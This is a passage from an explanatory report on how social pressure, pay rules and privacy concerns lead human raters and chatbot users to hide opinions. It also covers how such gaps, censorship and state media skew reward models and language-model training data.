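- She cares only about her average earnings.
- She takes part once, so she has no long-term record to protect.

A rater who favours B can still earn more by answering honestly when some of her peers do not. Suppose half of those who favour B say A instead. She now expects only 20% to say B, so under the old frequencies she would expect to earn 1.14 for A and 0.67 for B. But as the false answers enter the record, the recorded frequency of B falls from 30% to 15%. Her expected earnings become 0.94 for A and 1.33 for B, so she again earns more by answering honestly. If everybody hides B, however, the first person to say it matches nobody and earns nothing.

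Many firms pay bonuses only above a cutoff, which breaks the assumption about average earnings. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that a rater who always gives the rarest answer can have a better chance of the highest payment than an honest one. In the example, always saying B without reading the joke earns less on average than honesty (1.00 per item against 1.14), but it wins the top payment of 3.33 on 30% of items, compared with 12% for honesty. A bonus for a high enough score on a single item would therefore favor the rater who doesn't read. Zhang and colleagues' fix is to turn scores into lottery tickets for a fixed prize, although the simplest version makes it harder to tell good raters from bad ones.

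The serum also works better for labels such as "offensive" than for choices between two replies. A company can estimate from past ratings how often raters use a label. When a rater chooses between two replies in random order, "left" and "right" are each correct about half the time. Dividing the payment by 0.5 doubles it for both answers, so a rater who expects 60% of her peers to choose the reply she likes less can expect to earn 1.2 for going along with them and 0.8 for honesty. To correct for this, the company would need to know how popular each kind of reply normally is, which is much of what it is paying raters to find out.

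Even where the serum works, it changes only the raters' pay. In the example, honesty earns an extra 0.47 per item. A rater who expects a reviewer's disapproval to hurt her more than the extra pay would help her will still say A.

### How a formula can count a dissenter's vote against her

Some developers use a statistical model to combine ratings and find out who is reliable. The best-known one comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. As Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, describe it, the method assumes that each item has a true answer and each rater has a hidden error rate, and it estimates both together. In practice, it usually works like this:

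1. Guess the true answer to each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate from how often she differs from these guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

In a simple version with two possible answers, A and B, the vote of a rater with estimated accuracy p has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 at 90% accuracy, 0.85 at 70%, and zero at 50%, where the rater does no better than chance. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the model counts a vote for B as evidence for A.

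That is sensible when a rater has mixed up the "yes" and "no" buttons. It goes wrong when a careful rater sincerely disagrees with most of her colleagues. Suppose she has differed from the majority on 80% of past items, so the model estimates her accuracy at 20% and gives her vote a weight of −1.39. On a new item, she and two colleagues say B, while two others say A. Her four colleagues each have an estimated accuracy of 70%, so their votes cancel out. Her vote for B then adds 1.39 to the case for A, and the model gives A an 80% probability of being correct, although three of the five raters said B. When the model next updates her error rate, it counts this item as another mistake.

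Few people disagree with the majority so consistently. More often, a rater disagrees on one subject, such as religion, and agrees on most others. The model would then rate her as slightly less accurate overall and give her vote slightly less weight on every subject, including those where nobody disputes her answers. The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, but it still cannot represent two sincere opinions about the same item.

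Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, call this way of thinking the "noisy sensor" fallacy, because it treats a person with a different opinion as a faulty measuring instrument. Whether it is a fallacy depends on the task, since raters who give different counts of the people in a photograph can't all be right.

### What hidden answers do to a reward model

Pluralistic ignorance can hide a majority's opinion. Suppose 60% of raters privately prefer reply B to reply A, but they expect 60% of their peers to choose A. A third of those who prefer B therefore choose A. The recorded choices are then 60% for A and 40% for B, which matches what the raters expected.

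Honest answers would give B a lead of +0.41, as in the earlier example with ten raters. With the recorded answers, the lead is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The reward model learns a preference as strong as the real one, but in the wrong direction.

Agreement scores would not reveal the problem, because two randomly chosen raters give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) whichever reply 60% of raters choose.

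Other quality controls can make the error larger. If the developer trains on the majority choice of five raters, B wins about 32% of the votes and its lead drops to −0.77. If the developer keeps individual answers but dismisses a quarter of the raters who still say B, 30 answers for B remain against 60 for A, and B's lead is −0.69. If the remaining raters can see one another's answers, the dismissals could also set off a spiral of silence.

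A developer who stopped checking for outliers would face a different risk, that raters might misreport to pull the model towards their own preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They prove that, for one existing training method, a single such rater can in the worst case make the model almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole. They propose fitting a separate set of preferences to each rater's answers and taking the median, which limits any one rater's influence on the result without cutting anyone's pay for disagreeing.

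### What workers say about requesters

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) gives some idea of how workers experience these rules. Between 2019 and 2021, its two researchers conducted 55 interviews, mostly with data workers, and collected 210 instruction documents from three platforms operating in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. One client told raters, "We value your individual opinion", and in the same document warned that "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid."

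A rater who reads both sentences has to guess whether an unusual opinion counts as a low-quality response. Workers on the platforms could not settle the question by sending feedback to the client. At the Argentine company, managers encouraged workers to think about what the client might want.

Gonzalo, who worked for one of the platforms, described labelling hateful posts on social media. The instructions gave simple examples, but the real posts were harder and he had to interpret them himself. He said the client would mark his work as wrong if it did not consider a post hateful. For example, he thought the client would not count a call to kick Latinos out as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. He did not say how often he changed an answer for this reason.

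Munir and colleagues found similar accounts when they reviewed 346 papers on data labelling published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They call it "performative alignment" when workers suppress their own views and try to guess what the client wants because they fear they will not get paid. They associate it mainly with workers in poorer countries, who often have few other sources of income.

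Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers, but they looked for themes and did not count how many workers conform. They cite only three of those papers for their main statement of the claim. The three papers and Gonzalo's testimony establish that some workers feel the pressure, but a developer cannot tell from them whether it affects one rating in five or one in five hundred.

Munir and colleagues recommend that raters discuss their disagreements, so that someone who understands the context can explain it to the others. This could well help when raters are equals, but according to one participant in GlobalLogic's consensus meetings, the more domineering rater won those discussions.

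### Catching people who have not read the text

Companies have good reasons for checking agreement. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge whether Reddit posts and comments were for Brexit, against it or neither. Eight people labelled each one. In test batches, about 80% of answers had matched the majority, but in the first two full batches only 75% and 71% did. The researchers looked at the answers and found that a few very active workers were choosing labels at random or in a fixed pattern, without reading the text. These workers had passed Amazon's standard checks, including an approval rate of at least 98%.

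The researchers flagged workers who matched the majority of the other workers less than 25% of the time, and had other people redo their work. Agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%. For later batches, they accepted only workers who had matched the majority at least half the time on 20 or more items.

This is a strong case for some agreement check, because ratings from people who have not read the text are useless. The 25% threshold is also low enough to allow plenty of honest disagreement. The workers were judging what a post said, not giving their own opinion of Brexit, so they had less to hide.

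Agreement with the majority is a crude test of whether a worker has read the texts. Someone who picks one of three labels at random will match the majority about a third of the time, which is enough to escape the 25% rule but not to join the later batches. In the final dataset, 78% of the texts were labelled "neither", so a worker who always chose "neither" without reading would have scored very well. The rule is better at catching careless workers who favour the less common labels.

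The researchers also discarded texts as truly ambiguous if fewer than five of the eight workers agreed on them. Workers had agreed least about pro-Brexit texts, so this step probably removed a larger share of those than of the others. A developer who filtered ratings of chatbot replies the same way would lose many of the questions on which people's values differ.

Raters may disagree with others because they are careless, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that they can also be exhausted or lack expertise. A low agreement score alone does not show whether a rater needs rest, needs training or has a different opinion.

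### Checking raters against themselves

Dutta and colleagues tried to separate careless raters from dissenters by checking whether each person's answers were consistent with one another. They used two collections of online comments that Democrats, Republicans and independents had rated for offensiveness. They showed a language model ten of a rater's answers and had it predict the rest. If the predictions were poor, they treated the rater as inconsistent and removed her. Someone who finds every joke about her religion offensive would pass this test even if nobody agreed with her.

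They compared the method with CrowdTruth, which scores raters by their agreement with others. After filtering with each method, they measured how well a language model could predict what each political group found offensive, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one collection, the scores were 0.67 to 0.70 with the new method and 0.64 to 0.67 with CrowdTruth. In the other, they were 0.56 to 0.62 with the new method and 0.44 to 0.45 with CrowdTruth. The two methods also flagged largely different people, which suggests that many raters who disagree with the majority are consistent in their own views.

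The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the method keeps raters whose answers a language model can predict, and the test is whether a language model can predict the groups' answers. At the researchers' preferred setting, the method removed about 30% of raters from one collection and 45% from the other, and it generally removed Democrats at the lowest rate. This may simply be because the model interprets some groups' reasoning more accurately than others'. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias, and that their method can't reliably tell an inconsistency from a justified distinction between two comments.

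A self-consistency filter removes one reason for raters to hide their opinions, because they don't lose work for disagreeing with the majority. But like repeated questions, it doesn't detect raters who falsify their answers consistently.

### Whether following a rubric is falsification

Many raters work from a rubric, a set of written criteria for judging replies. As with InstructGPT, a rater who sets aside her own view to apply these criteria isn't falsifying a preference, because applying them is her job. She can think a company's policy on jokes is silly and still truthfully say that a joke breaks it. Meta's test of whether candidates agreed with its criteria can be a fair way to find people who apply them well.

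A rater falsifies her preference when the company asks for her own opinion and she gives the company's instead. One document seems to invite this by saying that individual opinions are valued while threatening to ban raters. Asking whether a post is hateful without specifying whose standard to use also seems to invite it.

A rater can also misreport what she thinks the rubric means. If she believes it forbids a reply but marks the reply acceptable because her reviewer reads the rubric differently, she is misstating a belief under pressure, which is called knowledge falsification. The company then misses a warning that its rubric is unclear.

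Even when raters follow a rubric honestly, their ratings can mislead people who use the data later. Developers often call such ratings "human preferences", so another team may train on them as if they reflected what people like rather than what one company asked for.

### A test for rater conformity

The worker interviews and datasets described here do not pair raters' private opinions with their recorded answers, so they cannot show how many answers an agreement rule changes. High agreement among raters is weak evidence for or against conformity. In OpenAI's work on summaries, hired workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, though the workers might have learned to anticipate the researchers' taste.

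An experiment like the one at Berkeley could settle the matter. Researchers would randomly assign raters to two groups. One would receive a flat fee and a credible promise that nobody could trace their answers, while the other would receive a bonus for agreement and know a reviewer might check their work. Everyone would rate the same replies and guess what most other raters would say. Some questions would have answers the researchers could verify, and others would concern religion, politics or offensive humour.

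If paying raters for agreement mainly makes them more careful, the second group should do better on the verifiable questions and show no particular shift on the contested ones. If it makes them conform, their answers to the contested questions should move towards what they think is popular, even when they are wrong about that. The researchers would also need to keep AI suggestions off the screen, since raters may agree because they all followed the same suggestion. They could add a third group that has the reviewer but receives the flat fee, to separate the fear of a reviewer from the attraction of a bonus.

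## Chatbot users who know their conversations may be used for training

Paid raters know somebody may check their answers. Ordinary chatbot users have no supervisor, but the company may store what they type, show some of it to reviewers and train a later model on it. A user who knows this might keep an unpopular opinion to herself even when she seems to be alone. This would distort a model only if she knows about the training, expects it to harm her, changes what she says as a result, and her conversations remain in the training data.

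### What companies do with conversations

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes the Keep Activity setting, which controls whether Google trains on a person's Gemini chats. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a similar setting for Claude. The three companies' rules in late 2026 are as follows.

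| Company | If the user allows training | If she does not | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may train on her conversations. | It does not train on her new conversations. | If she presses a thumb button, it may train on the whole conversation. |
| Google | It deletes her chats after 18 months by default, but keeps those that reviewers have read for up to three years. | It keeps her chats for 72 hours and does not train on them. | If she sends feedback, it may use the last 24 hours of her chats. |
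| Anthropic | It keeps her chats for up to five years. | It keeps her chats for 30 days. | If its systems flag a chat for safety review, it may train safety tools on it. |

All three also offer a temporary or incognito mode that keeps a chat out of training. Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok use conversations for training by default too, according to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a French guide to chatbot privacy. Meta's rules vary by country, and users in the European Union can object.

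People read some of these conversations. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to contractors, but it tells users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Anthropic says that its staff cannot read retained conversations by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. OpenAI contractors on Project Lily read real prompts without usernames.

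The Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, analysed the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, some kept chats indefinitely, and some offered no way to opt out. The rules were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, spread its rules over at least six documents.

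Anthropic presented its change, a few months later, as giving users a choice, and existing Claude users had to choose by 8 October to keep using it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users explicitly allowed it. If Wheeler is right, the Stanford finding fits Anthropic better after the change than before it.

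### Whether users know, and whether they mind

Survey estimates vary on how many people know that their chats may be used for training. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the United Kingdom who used a chatbot at least monthly, and 75.8% had already heard that companies train models on users' chats. In DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, a survey of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 53% did not know or were not sure that most chatbots use chats for training by default.

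DuckDuckGo promotes its chatbot, Duck.ai, as a private alternative, so it benefits if people find its competitors' practices alarming. But the two results are compatible. DuckDuckGo included people who don't use chatbots, and people can have heard of a practice without knowing it is the default.

Many users also misunderstand the controls. When Malki and colleagues showed people a setting for opting out of training, 36% wrongly thought it would also remove whatever a model had already learned from their chats. Users who believe they can take back their words later may speak more freely than they would if they understood the setting.

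In the British survey, about 74% of people were not concerned or only slightly concerned about training, and 9% chose one of the top two of five levels of concern. By comparison, 25% chose those levels for a company's staff reading chats, and 63% did for a cyberattack that published chats with users' names and email addresses. DuckDuckGo found that 58% were uncomfortable with training on their conversations, though people can be uncomfortable without being strongly concerned.

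Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge short scenarios in which somebody shared their conversations. The researchers randomly varied who received the data, why, and with what safeguards. Participants generally disliked the sharing, rating the average scenario 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness. Training future AI models scored no worse than other purposes, and about the same as improving users' experience. Collecting data without telling users lowered the score by about four points compared with asking for consent, and leaving in identifying information lowered it by two.

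These worries are mostly about exposure, fraud and profiling, whereas a spiral of silence requires an audience whose disapproval matters. A reviewer who does not know who wrote a message cannot shun its author, but a leak can show the message to people who do. Tran and colleagues mention that in August 2025 researchers found ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results because users had inadvertently shared them, and that some contained passport numbers and medical records. Someone who remembers this may worry that a colleague will read her chats. A retention period of several years may make her more cautious if people are warier of messages that last, as they are on social media. But none of these surveys asked whether users feared disapproval of their opinions.

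Research on how people search the web when they think a government is watching applies only loosely to chatbot users who know their conversations may be used for training, because those searchers may fear an authority that can investigate and punish them by name. Chatbot users who worry that a court could demand their chats would be a closer parallel, but only 25% of DuckDuckGo's respondents knew a court could do this.

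### Hiding a detail and hiding an opinion

Suppose a mother wants help writing to her daughter's school to oppose a popular new policy on phones. She might replace the names of the school and her daughter with placeholders, but the developer would still learn what she thinks. Or she might leave the names in and hide her opposition by asking for a neutral summary of both sides. Privacy research mostly measures the first kind of caution, while a model that is supposed to learn what people want is affected mainly by the second.

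If people speak more freely when they feel unidentifiable, a user who has removed her name may be franker about everything else. A developer who sees users deleting personal details therefore can't conclude that they are also censoring their views.

People seem to guard details much more closely than opinions. Malki and colleagues asked what users would be willing to tell a chatbot if it were relevant to the task. The shares who were not at all willing were:

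- 93.4% for bank details
- 69.7% for personal photos
- 47.9% for content from work
- 20.9% for health and medical history
- 16.6% for religion or political affiliation

The last figure is low, but it may understate the problem. Someone might be willing to mention which party she votes for and still hide an opinion that its supporters would condemn. The answers are also predictions about a hypothetical conversation. When asked what they had actually done, 27% said they had removed sensitive information from prompts.

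Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT to summarise emails, search contracts and draft messages. The assigned material contained names, addresses and social security numbers, but the students did not know the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none used the setting for opting out of training.

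In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of sensitive information. It offered to disguise the information and displayed the opt-out setting. Eight students now disguised at least some of the flagged items, and four opted out of training. So people who know about a risk in general may ignore it while they work, and a timely reminder can change what they send. The material was invented, though, and contained sensitive details rather than opinions, so the study cannot show whether the same reminder would make someone less candid about politics.

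Awareness may also fail to change behaviour because people have given up. Some of the British users responded to their distrust of AI companies by being careful about what they shared, but others saw no point. One said "not using the app doesn't even protect you".

### Users who want to teach the AI something

People may also change their behaviour because they want to influence the model. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about the money will therefore accept $2 out of $10, but many people reject such offers as unfair.

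The researchers ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, and told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game. These participants rejected unfair offers more often, although it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them their decisions no longer trained the AI. In WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool calls this an example of habit formation.

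Participants seem to have been motivated more by teaching the AI than by fear. The researchers recorded everyone's decisions, so participants who were not training an AI were also being observed. Nobody threatened to punish participants for accepting a low offer, and rejecting one cost them money. Fear of exposure also seems to have little effect on this kind of decision. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found that the threat of a privacy leak did not change how people bargained with algorithms, although uncertainty about leaks made them avoid personalised AI.

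Even so, participants may have been acting less deliberately than "teaching" suggests. The researchers had not asked about their motives, and Kool said that training an AI might have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The team investigated this in three experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025). Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals or to other people's. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them more immediately and could have trained an AI that accepted unfair offers from them later. They rejected the offers anyway, and the researchers took this as a sign that they were relying more on intuition than calculation.

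In the 2024 experiments, the researchers told some participants directly that they were training an AI, but real users can skip the notice. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some people decide whether to contribute to training and whether to read about how an AI would use their data. Most agreed to contribute, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed notice had about the same effect as a brief one.

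The researchers conclude that information about training changes the data only when people engage with that information. This is plausible, but participants chose whether to read it, and those who did may already be more inclined to reject unfair offers. Either way, a developer using the usual consent screen would collect data from two groups that behave differently, without knowing who belonged to which.

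Fear and the wish to teach the model would distort users' stated opinions in different directions. A frightened user shifts what she says towards whatever she thinks is respectable, which makes the majority's lead look larger. A user who wants to teach the model shifts towards what she thinks it ought to learn, which may be a minority view that she states more firmly than usual. This need not be preference falsification, since she may sincerely want an AI to behave more fairly than she does. But a developer would be wrong to treat her decisions as a record of how people ordinarily behave.

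No experiment in this series measured political or religious opinions. A later preprint by the same team, *Partisan by proxy*, comes closer. Its subtitle, as listed in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), is about people favouring their own group when they train AI.

### Secrets that people tell chatbots

There is also evidence that people are unusually frank with chatbots. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The figure was 56% among self-described AI enthusiasts. It was 43% among users who were parents with children at home and 25% among those without.

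Users may have told someone else these things, because the question would also count a woman who tells a chatbot and her doctor about an illness, but not her mother. The question also doesn't separate opinions from other secrets. Still, the answers suggest that chats contain material people would be very unlikely to post under their own names, or even under a lasting pseudonym. On Reddit, for comparison, people who felt outnumbered on a political subject were likely to post their view only about 28% of the time.

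Evidence from Tran and colleagues suggests that this frankness doesn't depend on ignorance, so chats may not become more guarded as more people learn about training. Their participants tended to disagree that their conversations would stay private, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 27% mental health, perhaps because they needed the help.

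Fewer of them mentioned politics (19%) or religion (9%), where a hidden opinion would matter most. Some of the others may have avoided these subjects, but a simpler explanation is that people mostly use chatbots for tasks, and few tasks require a political opinion. People are probably franker about personal troubles in chats than in public posts. It is less clear whether they are also franker about contested opinions, because none of these studies compared what the same person said in both places.

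### Who remains in the training data

Opting out can change the data even if nobody censors themselves. If people with unpopular opinions are more likely to opt out, their views become rarer in the conversations the company collects. This selection effect resembles self-censorship in the data because both remove opinions without replacing them.

Opting out probably has little effect at present on the mix of views in the training data. Of the British users, 7.1% had opted out and 29% had known that they could. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users hold an unpopular view and 71 users opt out. Even if all 71 hold that view, its share among the remaining users falls only from 40% to 35%.

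The effect could grow if companies made the setting more visible. In Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' study, four of the ten students opted out once they had a panel that displayed it. If 40% of all users opted out, and people with the unpopular view were twice as likely to do so as everyone else, that view's share would fall from 40% to 29%. But nobody has established that people with unpopular views are more likely to opt out. In the British survey, people who used chatbots for work or used several chatbots were more likely to have opted out, but these comparisons are very imprecise because only 15 people had done so. The survey did not compare people by political opinion.

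An easy opt-out might also reduce self-censorship among those who stay in, because the most worried users would have opted out. One student trusted the setting so much that he stopped disguising personal information after opting out. If others react the same way, they will speak most freely in the conversations that the company has promised not to train on.

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training presses a thumb button, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, including anything she wrote because she thought it would stay out. Opted-out users would then be represented only by chats containing a reply they felt strongly enough to rate. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much any of this affects a finished model, because a policy that permits training on a conversation does not show how often the company does it or what the model learns from it. King and colleagues found that the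 policies often lacked essential information about developers' practices.

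## Opinions and knowledge missing from public text

A chatbot learns most of what it knows about the world from public text. People who hide an opinion in public usually hide their reasons for it too, so the text can lack facts and arguments as well as opinions.

People who falsify a preference often also misstate what they know, a practice Kuran called knowledge falsification. Suppose a teacher privately thinks her school's new reading curriculum is failing, but her colleagues praise it. If she only says she likes it, somebody may ask why, so she mentions the pupils who have improved and leaves out those who still can't read. This misleads her colleagues about both her opinion and the pupils' progress.

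In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran argued that the damage grows over time. An older generation may dislike an institution but keep quiet about its faults. Younger people hear only what their elders felt safe to say, so they may support the institution sincerely, unaware of its faults or of the alternatives. A secret ballot would then find no hidden opposition.

Kuran thought such a loss was most likely when people learned about the subject mostly from others rather than from experience, no open dissenters remained, and the society was closed to outside influences.

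### Kuran's conditions applied to a language model

A language model depends on other people's knowledge even more than a person does. A parent can notice that her child can't read, whatever the school says, but a model has only what people have written about the school. Programming and mathematics are partial exceptions, because in those fields a model can also learn from automatic checks.

The condition about dissenters is harder to meet. Someone who criticised the curriculum in 1990 may have died or changed sides, but if she wrote an article and it is still online, a developer can train on it. An old article is less effective than a living dissenter, who could respond to new arguments as the curriculum's supporters keep publishing.

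Developers collect text from many countries, including criticism of governments that is unavailable to the people living under them. But a model may learn this criticism in one language and still repeat the official account in another.

How much a model loses depends on what happened to the view:

- **Unwritten:** nobody published it, so the developer has nothing to collect.
- **Rare:** somebody published it, but other text vastly outnumbers it.
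- **Seldom offered:** the model has learned it but hardly ever produces it.

### Unwritten views in a censored encyclopedia

Researchers can look for missing text by comparing two sources written under different rules. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, with the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike. Baidu Baike had 16 million entries in 2019, 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia, which made it attractive as training data. But Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names. It had no page for the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square, and the researchers got an error when they tried to create similar pages.

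The researchers used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, to measure whether political terms were closer to words for stability and prosperity or to words for chaos and decline. Terms for freedom, democracy and collective action were 0.50 to 0.66 standard deviations more negative in the Baidu embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones, while terms for the Communist Party were 1.05 standard deviations more positive. When the researchers instead used a general list of positive and negative words, the differences for democracy and the Party remained, but those for freedom and collective action nearly vanished.

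Baidu's embeddings placed dissidents closer to chaos and decline than Wikipedia's did, as the researchers had expected, but were more positive about them on the general list. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike had too little text about these people to give a clear result. Wikipedia had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 dissidents, despite being much smaller. If they are right, a lack of text about someone leaves a model with only weak associations, rather than the hostile ones that propaganda can produce.

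The choice of encyclopedia also affected how programs classified news headlines as positive or negative. The researchers trained the programs on the same labelled headlines but with different embeddings. Their best program was 82.8% accurate with Baidu's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. But it rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively with Baidu's embeddings, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed.

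Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they couldn't separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. State censorship is also only a proxy for social pressure. A censor can delete what people have willingly written and a government can publish its own text, while neighbours and colleagues mostly make people reluctant to write. The comparison suggests how missing and slanted text affects a language program, but it can't show how much text social pressure removes in a country where people may legally publish what they like. The real-name rule comes closest to social pressure because it could make editors cautious, but the researchers did not measure its effect separately.

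Text can also be missing for reasons other than fear. Yang and Roberts cite a study of China's 2005 block of Wikipedia, which found that people who were not blocked also contributed less because they had lost much of their audience.

### Rare views and state media

When a government suppresses one side and promotes the other, the suppressed view may survive in the training data but be heavily outnumbered. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for text from Chinese state-coordinated media and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. State media can make up a larger share of all text in less widely used languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a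 dataset of 118 million state media articles, puts the share at up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, on state-coordinated articles. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. This shows that such text can change a model's answers. But the researchers concentrated the articles in a separate stage after the original training, and the same articles mixed into trillions of words might have less effect.

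Commercial models behave as one would expect if they had learned from such text. Nine people compared Chinese and English answers without knowing the original language of each, and in 75.3% of comparisons they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. The team ran these tests in 2023 and 2024, and one member, Messing (2026), repeated the main studies on current models. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom went with more pro-government answers in the country's main language relative to English (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models also completed distinctive phrases from state media more often than the older ones had.

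People in some of these countries may sincerely support their governments, which could explain the correlation. Frye and colleagues found little sign in 2015 that Russians were lying to pollsters about Putin. A model that repeats favourable Russian text could therefore be roughly right about what Russians think of their government, even if it is misleading about the government itself.

On some subjects, the law punishes dissent, so one-sided text is weak evidence that people sincerely agree. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, points out that Russia effectively criminalises public disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights. The model's developers therefore filtered Russian-language text by topic. Even if filtering removes the official view, the opinions Russians were afraid to write are still missing.

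### Views that a model has learned but seldom offers

The rarity of a fact in the training text may affect how easily a model recalls it more than whether the model learns it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as learned if the model could supply it when shown the preceding passage, and tested recall with differently worded questions about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had learned 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning at length first. These models were only a few percentage points less likely to have learned obscure facts than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

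Extended reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had learned but could not recall directly. Models may still be unable to produce some of the others. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model knew an answer perfectly, by the paper's measure, but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated tries. These findings may not extend to unpopular opinions, because developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, and a view that appears in a few forum posts would be much harder to learn than an obscure encyclopedia entry.

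Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the range of claims that models make when people ask open questions. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, divided the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If p is each group's share of the claims, their measure of diversity is

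D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Ten equally common claims give a score of 10. Two equally common claims give a score of 2, but if one makes up 90% of the total, the score drops to 1.38. A model that mentions a minority view one time in ten therefore scores closer to a model that never mentions it than to one that gives both views equally often.

Diversity rose from one generation of models to the next in every family except Qwen. GPT-5, the most diverse model tested, scored 2,621 on average, while the top 40 Google results for each topic scored at least 3,110. The claims in those results had already been written down, so unwritten views can't explain the 18.7% gap. Newer models may have narrowed it. Letting models consult search results raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600.

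A higher score for variety isn't always better, because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones. Small models scored higher than large ones, and some of their extra variety may be mistakes. Wright and colleagues suggest instead that large models memorise more, which narrows their answers.

The study also suggests that international training data may not protect a model from the influence of a closed society. The researchers compared the models' claims about particular countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The models reflected the English version significantly more for five of the eight countries, and the local version significantly more for none. An unpopular view published in the local language may therefore still be missing from the answers English speakers receive.

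Training on human ratings can narrow a model's answers even if every rater is honest. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer the more conventional of two equally correct replies. If so, even a reward model that captured their preferences perfectly would favour conventional replies, and collecting more ratings would not help. Narrow answers therefore don't show that raters hid anything. They are also not inevitable, since the paper finds that some models' answers vary more than the text they are supposed to match.

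### Upvotes as preference labels

Researchers have also used public votes in place of paid ratings. The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* contains 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments for training reward models. Early comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them, so the dataset treats a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other comment and still scored higher. *VPO* (2024) also used the scores to set the strength of each preference.

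Researchers still use preference data from Reddit. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the Stanford comparisons, and *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses upvotes on Reddit stories and jokes. According to the Stanford dataset's documentation, Anthropic has also collected preferences from Reddit, using a different method.

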